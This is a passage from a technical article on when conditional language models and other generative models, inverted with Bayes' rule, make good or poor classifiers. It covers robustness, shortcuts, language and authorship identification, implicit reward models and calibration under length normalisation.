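| Encoder | 51.1 | 32.2 | 47.8 | 37.8 |
| Label-first model | 37.8 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 30.0 |

The encoder was more robust in all four cases. Random replacements harmed every model more than gaps did, probably because the word after a gap often still fits what came before it, while a random word rarely does.

The log-odds formula suggests why an implied classifier is sensitive to this kind of damage. Each random token adds a term to the sum and changes the context for every later token. That term can be large because the token is very improbable under every label, and the ratio of two tiny, badly estimated probabilities can be far from one. Bayes' rule gives these terms full weight, whereas an encoder can learn to give random tokens little weight.

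Implied classifiers also seem more sensitive to rounding errors. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa and colleagues switched trained classifiers from 32-bit numbers to a less precise 16-bit format. This changed about 1% of the labels from a label-first GPT-2 model and none from a discriminative BERT model. Such numerical changes altered a label only when the top two classes were nearly tied. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using Bayes' rule.

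### Misleading cues

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about robustness. They study shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany a label in the training data but aren't what the label is about. For example, if most training comments that mention a certain group of people have the same label, a classifier can score well by looking for the mention, but it will then fail on the exceptions.

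CivilComments is a benchmark of online comments labelled toxic or not. It measures a classifier's accuracy both overall and on the group of comments where the classifier does worst. Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch.

| | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, standard training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative, equal numbers of each label | 90.1% | 58.1% |
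| Generative, label first | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier gained eight points on the worst group and lost almost eleven overall. Balancing the labels alone gave the discriminative classifier more than half of that gain, and it lost half a point overall. Site operators who care about both figures might well prefer the balanced discriminative classifier.

A second experiment helps explain the difference. Li and colleagues put the label after the text and trained the same autoregressive network to predict only the label. It scored 91.4% overall and 35.7% on the worst group. Training it to predict both the text and the label hardly changed these figures. The better result on the worst group therefore came from predicting the text from the label, not from the type of network or from practice at predicting text.

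Their explanation is that a discriminative model can use a shortcut to label most of the training comments correctly and confidently. Its loss on those comments then falls almost to zero, so they have little further effect on the network, and the model memorises the exceptions instead of learning a better rule. A generative model has to predict every word, and it can always predict some of them better, so it keeps learning from all the comments.

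Li and colleagues checked this by measuring the gradient for each comment, which shows how strongly that comment changes the network during training. In the discriminative model, the gradients for typical comments soon fell close to zero. In the generative model, they stayed about as large as the gradients for the exceptions and rose slightly.

Learning about every feature doesn't determine how much weight each one gets. A simulation shows when a generative classifier's weighting helps. Each example had one genuine feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. When the genuine feature varied little within each class, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands of examples. But when the genuine feature varied four times as much,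 the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, both overall and on the examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label.

Generative classifiers therefore seem to rely most on the features that agree with the label most consistently. This protects them from a shortcut only if the genuine feature is more consistent. Toxicity data don't always meet that condition, as the GeDi guide's bias against African-American English shows. *Same Text, Different Prediction* cites later work that found generative classifiers are not inherently immune to shortcuts.

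The two findings on robustness are compatible because the tests differ. Kasa and colleagues damaged words at random, whereas Li and colleagues left the text intact and looked at comments where a familiar cue points to the wrong label. Adding up evidence from every token can limit the effect of a single misleading cue, but it also lets every damaged token affect the result.

However, the evidence on shortcuts in text is limited, because CivilComments is the only text benchmark of the five that Li and colleagues used. The other four consist of images, such as photographs of birds and satellite pictures, and the generative classifier was also more accurate overall on three of them. The low overall score on CivilComments is more relevant to language models than those image results.

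### Identifying languages

Nearly every word in a Portuguese sentence is evidence that the sentence is Portuguese, while a film review may contain only a few words that reveal the writer's opinion. Language identification therefore suits a method that adds up evidence from every token, and it is less harmed by the false assumption that words are independent.

UniLID, the system by Meister and colleagues that keeps a separate table of token probabilities for each language, does well with little training data. They compared it with fastText, a widely used discriminative classifier, on Wikipedia text in 235 languages. With five training samples per language, UniLID was right 69% of the time and fastText 10.5%. With 50 samples, UniLID reached 93%.

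On the full training data for 1,940 languages, the basic version of UniLID scored slightly lower than fastText, with a macro-F1 of 0.933 against 0.944. It kept its advantage on unfamiliar kinds of text, scoring 0.420 against fastText's 0.160 on short sentences contributed by volunteers after training on Wikipedia. When Meister and colleagues replaced up to 10% of characters at random, the two systems performed about equally well. At 25%, fastText was more accurate (89% against 86%), which is consistent with what Kasa and colleagues found with random tokens.

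UniLID's errors show a weakness of comparing separately fitted models. Almost a third of its wrong answers named languages that together account for less than 4% of the test lines. Most of these languages had fewer than 18,000 training samples. Their tables of token probabilities had stayed close to the starting point, where every token is equally probable, and so gave a moderate probability to text in many languages. Such a model can give a text a higher probability than the correct language's model does if the correct model is more specific but fits the text poorly.

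Meister and colleagues corrected for this by limiting the probability of tokens that never occurred in a language's training data, and by reconsidering close decisions in favor of languages that had been predicted too often. On texts they had not used to choose the settings, macro-F1 rose from 0.916 to 0.949, compared with 0.933 for fastText. A generative classifier can therefore outperform one trained for the job even with a lot of data, although here it needed an extra rule that isn't part of Bayes' rule.

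### Identifying authors

An author's habits also show throughout a text. Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, further trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each candidate author's writing. They attributed a disputed text to the author whose copy gave it the lowest perplexity, which is the author Bayes' rule would pick with equal priors. The table compares this method with BERT, a pre-trained discriminative transformer, and with a classifier that uses n-grams, which are short sequences of words or characters.

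| | Authors | Texts per author | GPT-2 per author | BERT | N-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 1,300 | 83.6% | 75.0% | 72.3% |
| Film comments | 62 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| News, CCAT50 | 50 | 100 | 74.9% | 65.7% | 76.7% |
| News, *Guardian* | 13 | 34 | 94.5% | 84.2% | 100.0% |

The GPT-2 models beat BERT on all four datasets, but the n-gram classifier did best on the two with the fewest texts per author. The GPT-2 models are therefore not always the most accurate when data is scarce, and a simpler model may need even fewer examples.

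The log-probabilities of single tokens also show which words led to an attribution. In one blog post that Huang and colleagues analysed, "refuses" and "painfully" counted towards the correct author, while "crappy" counted towards the runner-up.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens by one of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They held out one book per author and repeated the experiment ten times with different random choices. The correct author's model always predicted the held-out book best, for an accuracy of 100%. The test was easy, since there were only eight candidates and a whole book provides a lot of evidence. The same method attributed the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson rather than L. Frank Baum, which is also the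 view of most scholars today.

They trained each model until its loss reached the same value, to make the comparison between authors fair. This guards against the problem UniLID had, where one model fits its training data much less closely than another.

Stropkay and colleagues also tested which features of a text identify its author. When they replaced function words such as "the" and "of" with a placeholder, the models still reliably recognised six of the eight authors. The models recognised five when only the function words were left, and three when each word was replaced by its part of speech. Content words and function words therefore both carry information about the author, as one would expect if the evidence is spread through the text.

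Training a model for each author may not be necessary. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the log-probabilities of a general-purpose language model. For deciding whether two texts have the same author, this worked much better than prompting models of similar size. Accuracy improved consistently with model size.

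### What favours each kind of classifier

Yogatama, Kasa and Li and their colleagues all trained their classifiers from scratch. That makes the comparison clean, but most people would now start from a pre-trained network. Such a network has already learned a great deal about language, so a discriminative classifier built on it needs fewer labeled examples.

In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained a naive Bayes variant, logistic regression and two pre-trained networks, DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and Qwen3-8B (eight billion), on about 10,000 labelled texts per dataset. They also asked a 27-billion-parameter model to label texts without giving it any examples.

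| | Amazon reviews (2 labels) | AG News (4 labels) | 20 Newsgroups (20 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.2% | 89.1% | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | 88.7% | 88.4% | 67.3% |
| DistilBERT | 93.5% | 90.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.2% | 93.3% | 76.3% |
| 27B model, no examples | 97.8% | 89.0% | 71.8% |

DistilBERT overtook naive Bayes at about 250 labelled examples on the first two datasets, but never on 20 Newsgroups, which has only about 565 training texts per label and some unreliable labels. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the trained classifiers on all three datasets. Sada and colleagues did not test a pre-trained label-first generator, which might have gained as much from pre-training. The authorship results suggest that such a generator can, because the per-author GPT-2 models were more accurate than BERT even though both were pre-trained.

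A discriminative classifier is therefore the better choice when the labels are fixed, there are thousands of examples, and a few words can decide the answer, as with star ratings. It also trains faster. Yogatama and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to train a discriminative model on their smallest dataset and two hours to train a generative one.

An implied classifier is more likely to be more accurate than a purpose-built one when each label has only a few examples, when new labels keep arriving, or when most of the text carries evidence about the label. It also needs a network that is large enough to model the text and fits it about equally well under every label. Anyone who already has a conditional language model can use it as a classifier without further training, which may be worthwhile even if a purpose-built classifier would be a few points more accurate.

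## Why can a good generator imply a poor classifier?

A conditional language model can predict text well even if it makes poor use of its control code, because the code explains very little of what makes text hard to predict.

Suppose a model writes film reviews under two equally common codes, "positive" and "negative". A review has 200 tokens, and the model's loss averages 3 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and a loss of 3 nats means that the token had a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.) The whole review then costs 600 nats. A model that ignores the code can do no better than average the two distributions:

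$$p(x)=\tfrac12\,p(x\mid\text{positive})+\tfrac12\,p(x\mid\text{negative})$$

A model that ignores the code can give each review the average of its probabilities under the two codes. This average is at least half the review's probability under its own code. Halving a probability adds log 2, or 0.693 nats, to the loss, so over a 200-token review, ignoring the code adds at most 0.0035 nats per token. That raises the perplexity from 20.09 to at most 20.16. But because the model gives each review the same probability under both codes, the classifier it implies does no better than chance.

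*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) makes this argument about images. With $C$ equally common labels, ignoring the labels lowers a model's log-likelihood by at most log $C$ per example, which is 2.3 nats for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand.

Bayes' rule shows where classification enters the training loss. For two equally common codes,

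$$-\log p(x\mid c)=-\log p(x)-\log p(c\mid x)-0.693$$

The term $-\log p(c\mid x)$ is the loss that a discriminative classifier minimises. Generative training therefore trains the implied classifier too, but this term is tiny compared with the 600 nats for the text. Going from guessing to a well-calibrated 90% posterior would reduce the total loss by only 0.37 nats per review. Learning to predict actors' names slightly better could easily reduce it by more.

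Using the code badly can also produce a higher loss than ignoring it. If the model gives the correct code a posterior of 0.1%, its loss on that review is 6.2 nats higher than that of a model that ignores the code.

A model with exact probabilities would use the code fully and be the Bayes classifier. But a model with limited size, data and training time may ignore the code, because it can reduce its loss more by learning other things. A team that monitors only perplexity could easily miss the problem. Comparing the probabilities of held-out texts under the right and wrong codes would reveal it.

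### When small errors outweigh the evidence

Suppose a review's true log-probability is −600 under "positive" and −602 under "negative". The odds are then 7.4 to 1, and the posterior for "positive" is 88%. Now suppose the model underestimates every token's probability by 1.5% under "positive" and makes no errors under "negative". The log-probability under "positive" falls by 3 nats to −603, and the posterior falls to 27%. This error reverses the classification but raises the perplexity under "positive" only from 20.1 to 20.4.

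Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel across tokens. If the log-ratio has independent errors of about 0.1 nats (roughly 10%) per token, they typically add up to about 1.4 nats over 200 tokens. That would reverse the answer for about 8% of reviews with a true gap of 2 nats.

Errors that are the same under both codes do no harm at all. Writing $q$ for the model's probability and $p$ for the true one, we can split the model's error into a shared part $s(x)$ and a part $d_c(x)$ that depends on the code:

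$$\log q(x\mid c)=\log p(x\mid c)+s(x)+d_c(x)$$

Subtracting the equation for code $b$ from the one for code $a$ removes the shared part:

$$\log\frac{q(x\mid a)}{q(x\mid b)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid a)}{p(x\mid b)}+d_a(x)-d_b(x)$$

A model might misestimate the log-probability of a review full of unfamiliar names by 20 nats and still classify it correctly, provided the error is the same under both codes. A single network that uses the same weights for every code probably makes many errors that cancel in this way. Fewer errors cancel between separately fitted models, which is why UniLID misclassified text in other languages as languages it had fitted poorly.

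Longer texts also help if the evidence keeps accumulating. With an average of 0.01 nats of evidence per token and the random errors above, 200 tokens give 2 nats of evidence with a typical error of 1.4 nats, while 2,000 tokens give 20 nats with a typical error of 4.5. This fits the perfect attribution of whole books to eight novelists. But a consistent error in favour of one code grows as fast as the evidence, so a longer text doesn't correct it.

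A generator guarantees a good classifier only if its probabilities are very close to the true ones. If $D$ is the generator's average extra loss per text compared with the true probabilities, and the priors are correct, Pinsker's inequality implies that the classifier's accuracy is within $\sqrt{2D}$ of the best possible. To guarantee accuracy within ten percentage points of the best, $D$ must be at most 0.005 nats for a 200-token review, or 0.000025 nats per token. Real language models almost certainly have a much larger $D$. When they classify well, it is because their errors cancel or the evidence is strong.

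### Image models that made little use of the label

Fetaya and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most of their experiments used a flow model, which computes an image's exact probability by reversibly transforming the image into simple random noise. They also used PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts tokens. They trained each model with the ordinary generative loss, then again with an extra term that heavily penalised a low posterior for the correct class. The table gives the accuracy and the average number of bits needed to predict each colour or brightness value. Fewer bits are better.

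| Model and data | Training | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, MNIST | Generative | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Flow, MNIST | With classification term | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| Flow, CIFAR10 | Generative | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow, CIFAR10 | With classification term | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR10 | Generative | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR10 | With classification term | 85.8% | 3.34 |

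For each type of model, the version that predicted images better was the worse classifier. PixelCNN++ with ordinary training had the lowest loss on CIFAR10 and was right only 25.5% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. (Comparing its loss with the flow model's is inexact because they added extra channels to the flow model's input.)

A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, so encoding it at 3.47 bits per value takes about 10,700 bits. Knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to can save at most 3.3 bits. The classification term raised the flow model's generative loss by 0.07 bits per value, or about 215 bits per image, which is 65 times that maximum saving. By generative loss alone, the model without this term is clearly better, even though it classifies less accurately.

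The flow model did much better on MNIST, even without the extra classification term. Knowing the digit makes most pixels easy to predict, whereas knowing that a photograph shows a cat leaves the cat's position, pose and surroundings open. To test this explanation, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the digits' black backgrounds with pieces of CIFAR10 photographs. The digits were still easy to recognise, but the images were much harder to predict. With the classification term, the model still reached 98% accuracy. However, like the CIFAR10 model, it gave a high probability to blends of two images from different classes, which belong to neither class. Fetaya and colleagues didn't report the model's accuracy on the images with photographic backgrounds without the classification term, so the experiment doesn't show directly that busy backgrounds make purely generative training produce worse classifiers.

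They also found that the probability a model assigns to an image under one label doesn't show whether the label is right, even when the model is a confident classifier. With ten classes, the right class gets a posterior of 99.999% if the image's log-probability is about 14 nats higher under it than under each of the others. Log-probabilities vary by far more than that from image to image, so an image with the wrong label doesn't stand out as improbable. The same applies to text.

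The problem is probably less severe for text than for photographs. In the film-review example, the code can reduce the loss by about 0.12%, roughly four times the percentage reduction that the label can give on CIFAR10. A model can also become a good classifier despite the weak incentive. Li and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, without any classification term, and as classifiers these beat discriminative ones on three of four image benchmarks. Their training loss weights errors differently from an exact likelihood, which may have helped.

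### When the model cannot fit the data

More data eventually corrects errors that come from having too few examples, but it may not help when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution. The setting that predicts text best may then classify poorly, even if another setting of the same model would classify well.

Suppose that every positive review is "very good" or "not bad", every negative one is "very bad" or "not good", and all four are equally common. A model that chooses the two words independently, given the code, can't represent how the words depend on each other. Its best fit gives each word a probability of 1/2 under both codes. Every review therefore has a probability of 1/4 under both codes, and the implied classifier gives it a probability of 1/2 of being positive.

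Another model keeps the same probabilities under "positive" but gives "very" and "bad" a probability of 0.9 each under "negative". "Very bad" then has a probability of 0.81 under "negative" and 0.25 under "positive", so the model classifies it correctly. It also classifies "very good" and "not bad" correctly, since each has a probability of only 0.09 under "negative". Only "not good" is wrong, so the accuracy is 75%. But the average loss rises from 1.39 to 1.90 nats per review, mainly because "not good" has a probability of just 0.01 under its own code. Generative training minimizes this loss, so it would choose the previous model, which is useless as a classifier.

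A transformer can learn this pattern, but it can be misspecified in other ways, for example because it is too small or its context window is too short.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, warn that inverting a generative model with Bayes' rule need not give a good classifier. Their method steers a diffusion model towards a label. At each step, the network estimates the noise in a partly finished image $z$, once with the label $c$ and once without it, and the method exaggerates the difference:

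$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z)$$

The method then subtracts the estimated noise from the image. If the estimates were exact, the exaggeration would push the image in the direction that most increases $p(z\mid c)/p(z)$. By Bayes' rule, that ratio is proportional to the posterior $p(c\mid z)$, so the method would follow an implied classifier. But a real network's estimates need not correspond to any classifier. Conditional language models avoid this problem because their next-token probabilities always define a probability for the whole text under each code.

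The method produces better-looking images, but it can also make the model a worse classifier. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) found this with their own image generator in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*. They suspect that the method concentrates probability on the most attractive images and makes the other probabilities less accurate.

Ho and Salimans cite two earlier works to support their warning. The more relevant is Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. They drew examples from two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters in 50 dimensions, one for each label, and gave the learners 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. The generative model had exactly the right form, and its fitting even started from the true parameters. Its error rate, averaged over 75 settings, was still 15.6%,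 compared with 14.9% for logistic regression that ignored the unlabelled examples and 14.1% for a version that used them. The best possible error rate was 7.7%.

The model was correct, so misspecification can't explain this result. Like the generative method that Efron studied, it had to estimate how every pair of features varies together, which takes many examples. With 100 unlabelled examples for every labelled one, the model became more accurate than logistic regression.

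Grandvalet and Bengio then made the model slightly wrong by drawing 2% of the examples from a much wider distribution. The generative model did worse than logistic regression at every sample size. Adding unlabelled examples reduced its errors at first, but increased them once the unlabelled examples greatly outnumbered the labelled ones. In a third experiment, the boundary between the labels ran through the middle of each cluster, and the generative model's error rose steadily with more unlabelled data. These two experiments show more directly how fitting the data better can make a classifier worse.

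The other work that Ho and Salimans cite, Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, is less relevant than it seems. It studies a Bayesian learner that chooses among infinitely many classifiers. In the paper's construction, one classifier is better than all the others, but for any number of training examples, some worse classifier labels all of them correctly. The learner falsely assumes that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every input, and it keeps preferring these worse classifiers. Even with unlimited data, its error rate can exceed the best classifier's by up to 16 percentage points, for example almost 36% instead of 20%.

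This learner applies Bayes' rule to decide which classifier is best, whereas an implied classifier applies it to decide which code a text carries. The theorem therefore doesn't show that inverting a text generator fails. Grünwald and Langford also point out that the distribution that best fits the data can classify worse than the best available classifier, and that point does apply to implied classifiers.

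### Rewards computed from log-probabilities

Developers use reward models, which score the quality of a response, to train chat assistants. An explicit reward model computes the score from the network's hidden state after it has read the whole response. An implicit reward model uses the response's probability instead. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

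where $\pi$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before this training, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale.

Apart from $\beta$, this is a log-likelihood ratio between two models. If $\pi$ were the distribution of good responses and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution of ordinary ones, the ratio would measure the evidence that a response is good, just as an implied classifier compares two codes. But developers train $\pi$ to give people's preferred response a higher reward than the rejected one, which is a discriminative aim, rather than to match the distribution of good responses. The reward also ranks different responses to one prompt, whereas an implied classifier ranks codes for one text.

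These differences make implicit rewards useful for separating two possible causes of poor classification. Fetaya and colleagues blame the generative loss. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, which had one to eight billion parameters. Both types used the same preferences and discriminative loss, so they differed only in how they computed the score. The table shows the share of response pairs that the reward models ranked correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences.

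| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on general chat, and the implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics instead, both kinds ranked about 97% of new pairs correctly. On another set of mathematics problems, whose solutions were worded differently, the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%, which is close to guessing.

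In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds of model ranked these wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed.

A good generator can imply a poor classifier because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. If training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word of a response, alternatives such as "Sure" tend to become less probable, even though they mean the same thing. Likewise, making "No" less probable can make other words for disagreement more probable. An explicit model avoids this competition because its score depends on the hidden state, which is often similar for responses with similar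 meanings.

A poor generator can be a good classifier. This is evidence against another explanation for the poor results, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), but it never generated a correct route. It ranks routes only by how much their probability has changed compared with the reference model, so a correct route can rank first and still be far too improbable to generate.

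Wording could cause the same problem for an implied classifier. If a model is trained on only a few positive reviews, making "superb" more probable under "positive" may make "marvellous" less probable there. A large training set that expresses the same opinion in many ways should reduce the problem. Razin and colleagues didn't test models with control codes, so their figures don't show how large the effect would be.

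### What discriminative tuning repairs

Adding a classification term to the loss directly trains the model to use the code, which the generative loss only weakly rewards. This raised PixelCNN++'s accuracy from 25.5% to 85.8% but worsened its predictions of the images. GeDi's hybrid training involved a similar trade-off.

The trade-off between classifying images accurately and modelling them well depends partly on how the model uses the label. Fetaya and colleagues also built a flow model that reserves a small part of its internal description of an image for the class, so that the classification term has less effect on the rest. On MNIST, this model reached 99.3% accuracy at 1.00 bits per value, which was better on both measures than simply adding the term. On CIFAR10 the improvement was small, with 84.0% accuracy at 3.53 bits per value.

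Discriminative tuning doesn't remove every weakness. Even with the classification term, the flow model gave blends of two CIFAR10 images a slightly higher average probability than real images. Razin's implicit reward models failed on paraphrases, although they were trained discriminatively from the start.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve classification without making the generator worse. They used Condition Contrastive Alignment, a method for tuning image generators. It raises an image's probability under the right label and lowers it under a wrong one, both relative to the original model. Its loss uses the same kind of log-ratio that defines an implicit reward.

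They also found a problem in images that resembles sensitivity to paraphrase. Their generator represents an image as a sequence of tokens, and a change too small to see altered 69% of the tokens and noticeably shifted the image's probability. Averaging the probability over several slightly altered copies made the classifier more accurate without further training. With both changes to the method, and a shortcut that discards unlikely classes early, its accuracy on 100 classes of photographs was less than 1% below that of a diffusion classifier that needed 89 times as much computation. The equivalent for text would be to average the probability over several paraphrases under each code, which would multiply the computation for each text by the number of paraphrases.

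## Can the implied probabilities be taken at face value?

The implied probabilities usually can't be taken at face value, especially for long texts. An implied classifier can choose the right code and still give it a probability that is far too high, because small errors in the token probabilities add up.

Suppose a model's log-probability for each token is 0.05 nats higher under the code "positive" (about 5% in probability) for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, perhaps because the positive reviews in its training data had a chattier style. Over 200 tokens, this adds 10 nats to the log-likelihood ratio. With equal priors, a review that contains no real evidence either way then gets odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, and a posterior of 99.995%. At 2,000 tokens, the odds are $e^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{43}$ to 1.

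Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, states the general rule behind this accumulation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\|Q)$ is the average extra loss from using a model's probabilities $Q$ in place of the true ones $P$. For a whole text, it is the sum of the expected divergences at each token:

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\big]$$

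No term in the sum can be negative, so the divergence under one code never shrinks as the text gets longer. The posterior is accurate only if the errors under the two codes nearly cancel.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The double counting that affected "Hong" and "Kong" also makes naive Bayes overconfident. Suppose 60% of positive reviewers and 40% of negative ones use British spelling, and everyone spells consistently. If a review contains ten words such as "colour" and "theatre", the first one shows that the writer uses British spelling and the other nine add no information. With equal priors, the review has a 60% chance of being positive. Naive Bayes counts the ratio 0.6/0.4 once for each of the ten words, which gives odds of about 58 to 1 and a posterior of 98%.

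Both calculations choose "positive", so the double counting doesn't affect accuracy here. *Discriminative classification with generative features* corrects for it by learning a weight for each feature's log ratio. A weight of 0.1 on each of the ten words would restore the correct 60%.

An autoregressive model, which predicts each token from all the earlier ones, can avoid this error without any extra weights. After "colour", it can give "theatre" a high probability under both codes, so the later spellings have log ratios close to zero. But the network has to learn that the spellings tend to occur together, and a writer's preference for long sentences is probably harder to track than spelling.

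Texts that contradict their code are a particular problem. Suppose the two codes are equally common and 2% of the training labels are wrong. Even a review full of insults then has at most a 98% chance of carrying the label "negative", so its true log-likelihood ratio can't exceed log 49, or 3.9 nats, however long it is. An exact model would stay within this limit. After a page of insults under the code "positive", the label is probably wrong, so the model would give more insults nearly the same probability as under "negative". A real network is trained on very few examples of that combination, so it will probably keep underestimating the probability of insults under "positive", and the ratio will keep growing.

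Errors accumulate differently when models generate text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared models' average uncertainty per token on their own output with their average loss per token on human text. The two should match, but the uncertainty rose as the output got longer, because each odd token became part of the context for the next. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, were hardly better on ordinary prose. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues consider typical, reducing the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

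This result doesn't carry over directly to classification. When a model scores a human-written comment, the context is always the writer's actual words, and the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one position to the next. The result could matter for GeDi, whose guide scores text that another model has generated.

### What dividing by length does

Length normalisation, which GeDi uses to keep long texts from producing extreme posteriors, looks like a remedy for overconfidence. Writing $\Lambda(x)$ for the log-likelihood ratio and $n$ for the number of tokens, it gives

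$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}+\frac{\alpha}{n}\Lambda(x)$$

With equal priors and $\alpha=1$, the 200-token review with a ratio of 10 nats now has log-odds of 0.05, so its posterior falls from nearly 1 to 0.51. Nobody has checked how often such reviews are positive.

Dividing by length can also change how texts rank. Suppose a 20-token comment has 4 nats of evidence that it is toxic and a 400-token comment has 20 nats. Without normalisation, the longer comment has the higher posterior, at almost 100% against 98%. With $\alpha=1$, the shorter one does, at 55% against 51%. Moderators who start with the comments rated most likely to be toxic would therefore read these two in a different order under each formula.

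An unequal prior causes a further problem, because the formula divides the evidence, but not the prior, by the length. If only 10% of reviews are positive, the 10 nats of evidence would raise the posterior to 99.96% under Bayes' rule. With $\alpha=1$, the posterior is still only 10%, so the text has almost no effect.

The scale $\alpha$ can compensate for some of this. If all texts had the same length, $\alpha/n$ would be constant, and learning $\alpha$ would amount to temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a classifier's log-odds by one fitted number. Setting $\alpha=n$ would recover the ordinary posterior. But when lengths vary, a single $\alpha$ shrinks the evidence in long texts and inflates it in short ones. With equal priors and $\alpha=40$, the three-token opening "A dull film" from the earlier example would have about a one in 40 billion chance of being positive,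 instead of 14%.

Whether dividing by length makes sense depends on how the errors behave within a text. Suppose each token favours the correct code by $s$ nats on average, with independent variation of variance $v$. Suppose also that each text has its own spurious tilt, which affects all its tokens equally and varies between texts with mean zero and variance $u$. Then $\Lambda(x)$ has mean $sn$ under one code and $-sn$ under the other, with variance $vn+un^2$ under both. If it is normally distributed and the priors are equal, comparing the two densities gives the correct log-odds:

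$$\log\frac{p(a\mid \Lambda)}{p(b\mid \Lambda)}=\frac{2s}{v+un}\,\Lambda(x)$$

If there is no persistent tilt, $u$ is zero and the multiplier is the same at every length, so ordinary temperature scaling is the right correction. If there is a persistent tilt, the multiplier for long texts approaches $2s/(un)$, which is length normalisation with $\alpha=2s/u$.

The table uses $s=0.05$, $v=0.1$ and a typical tilt of 0.05 nats per token ($u=0.0025$). With these values, the ordinary posterior would be exactly right if there were no tilt. Each row gives the posterior for a text with the average amount of evidence for its length.

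| Tokens | Evidence in nats | Bayes' rule, uncorrected | Normalised, α = 1 | Normalised, α = 40 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 62% | 51% | 88% | 60% |
| 200 | 10 | 99.995% | 51% | 88% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 51% | 88% | 88% |

The uncorrected posterior is nearly right for the shortest text, and $\alpha=40$ is nearly right for the longest. No single value of $\alpha$ works at all three lengths. GeDi fits $\alpha$ to whole texts during hybrid training, but then uses the same value from the first generated token onwards.

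Experiments also show that dividing by length can determine which model looks better calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes by sorting predictions into bins by stated probability. The error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

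In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) used this measure on language models that sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five types. They scored each type's name after the sentence (direct scoring), and the names were three to five tokens long. When they summed the log-probabilities of a name's tokens, the error averaged 0.097 for BioMistral, a biomedical model, and 0.237 for Mistral-Instruct, a general model trained to follow instructions. When they took the mean over the tokens instead, the error averaged 0.290 for BioMistral and 0.096 for Mistral-Instruct. Each model's accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

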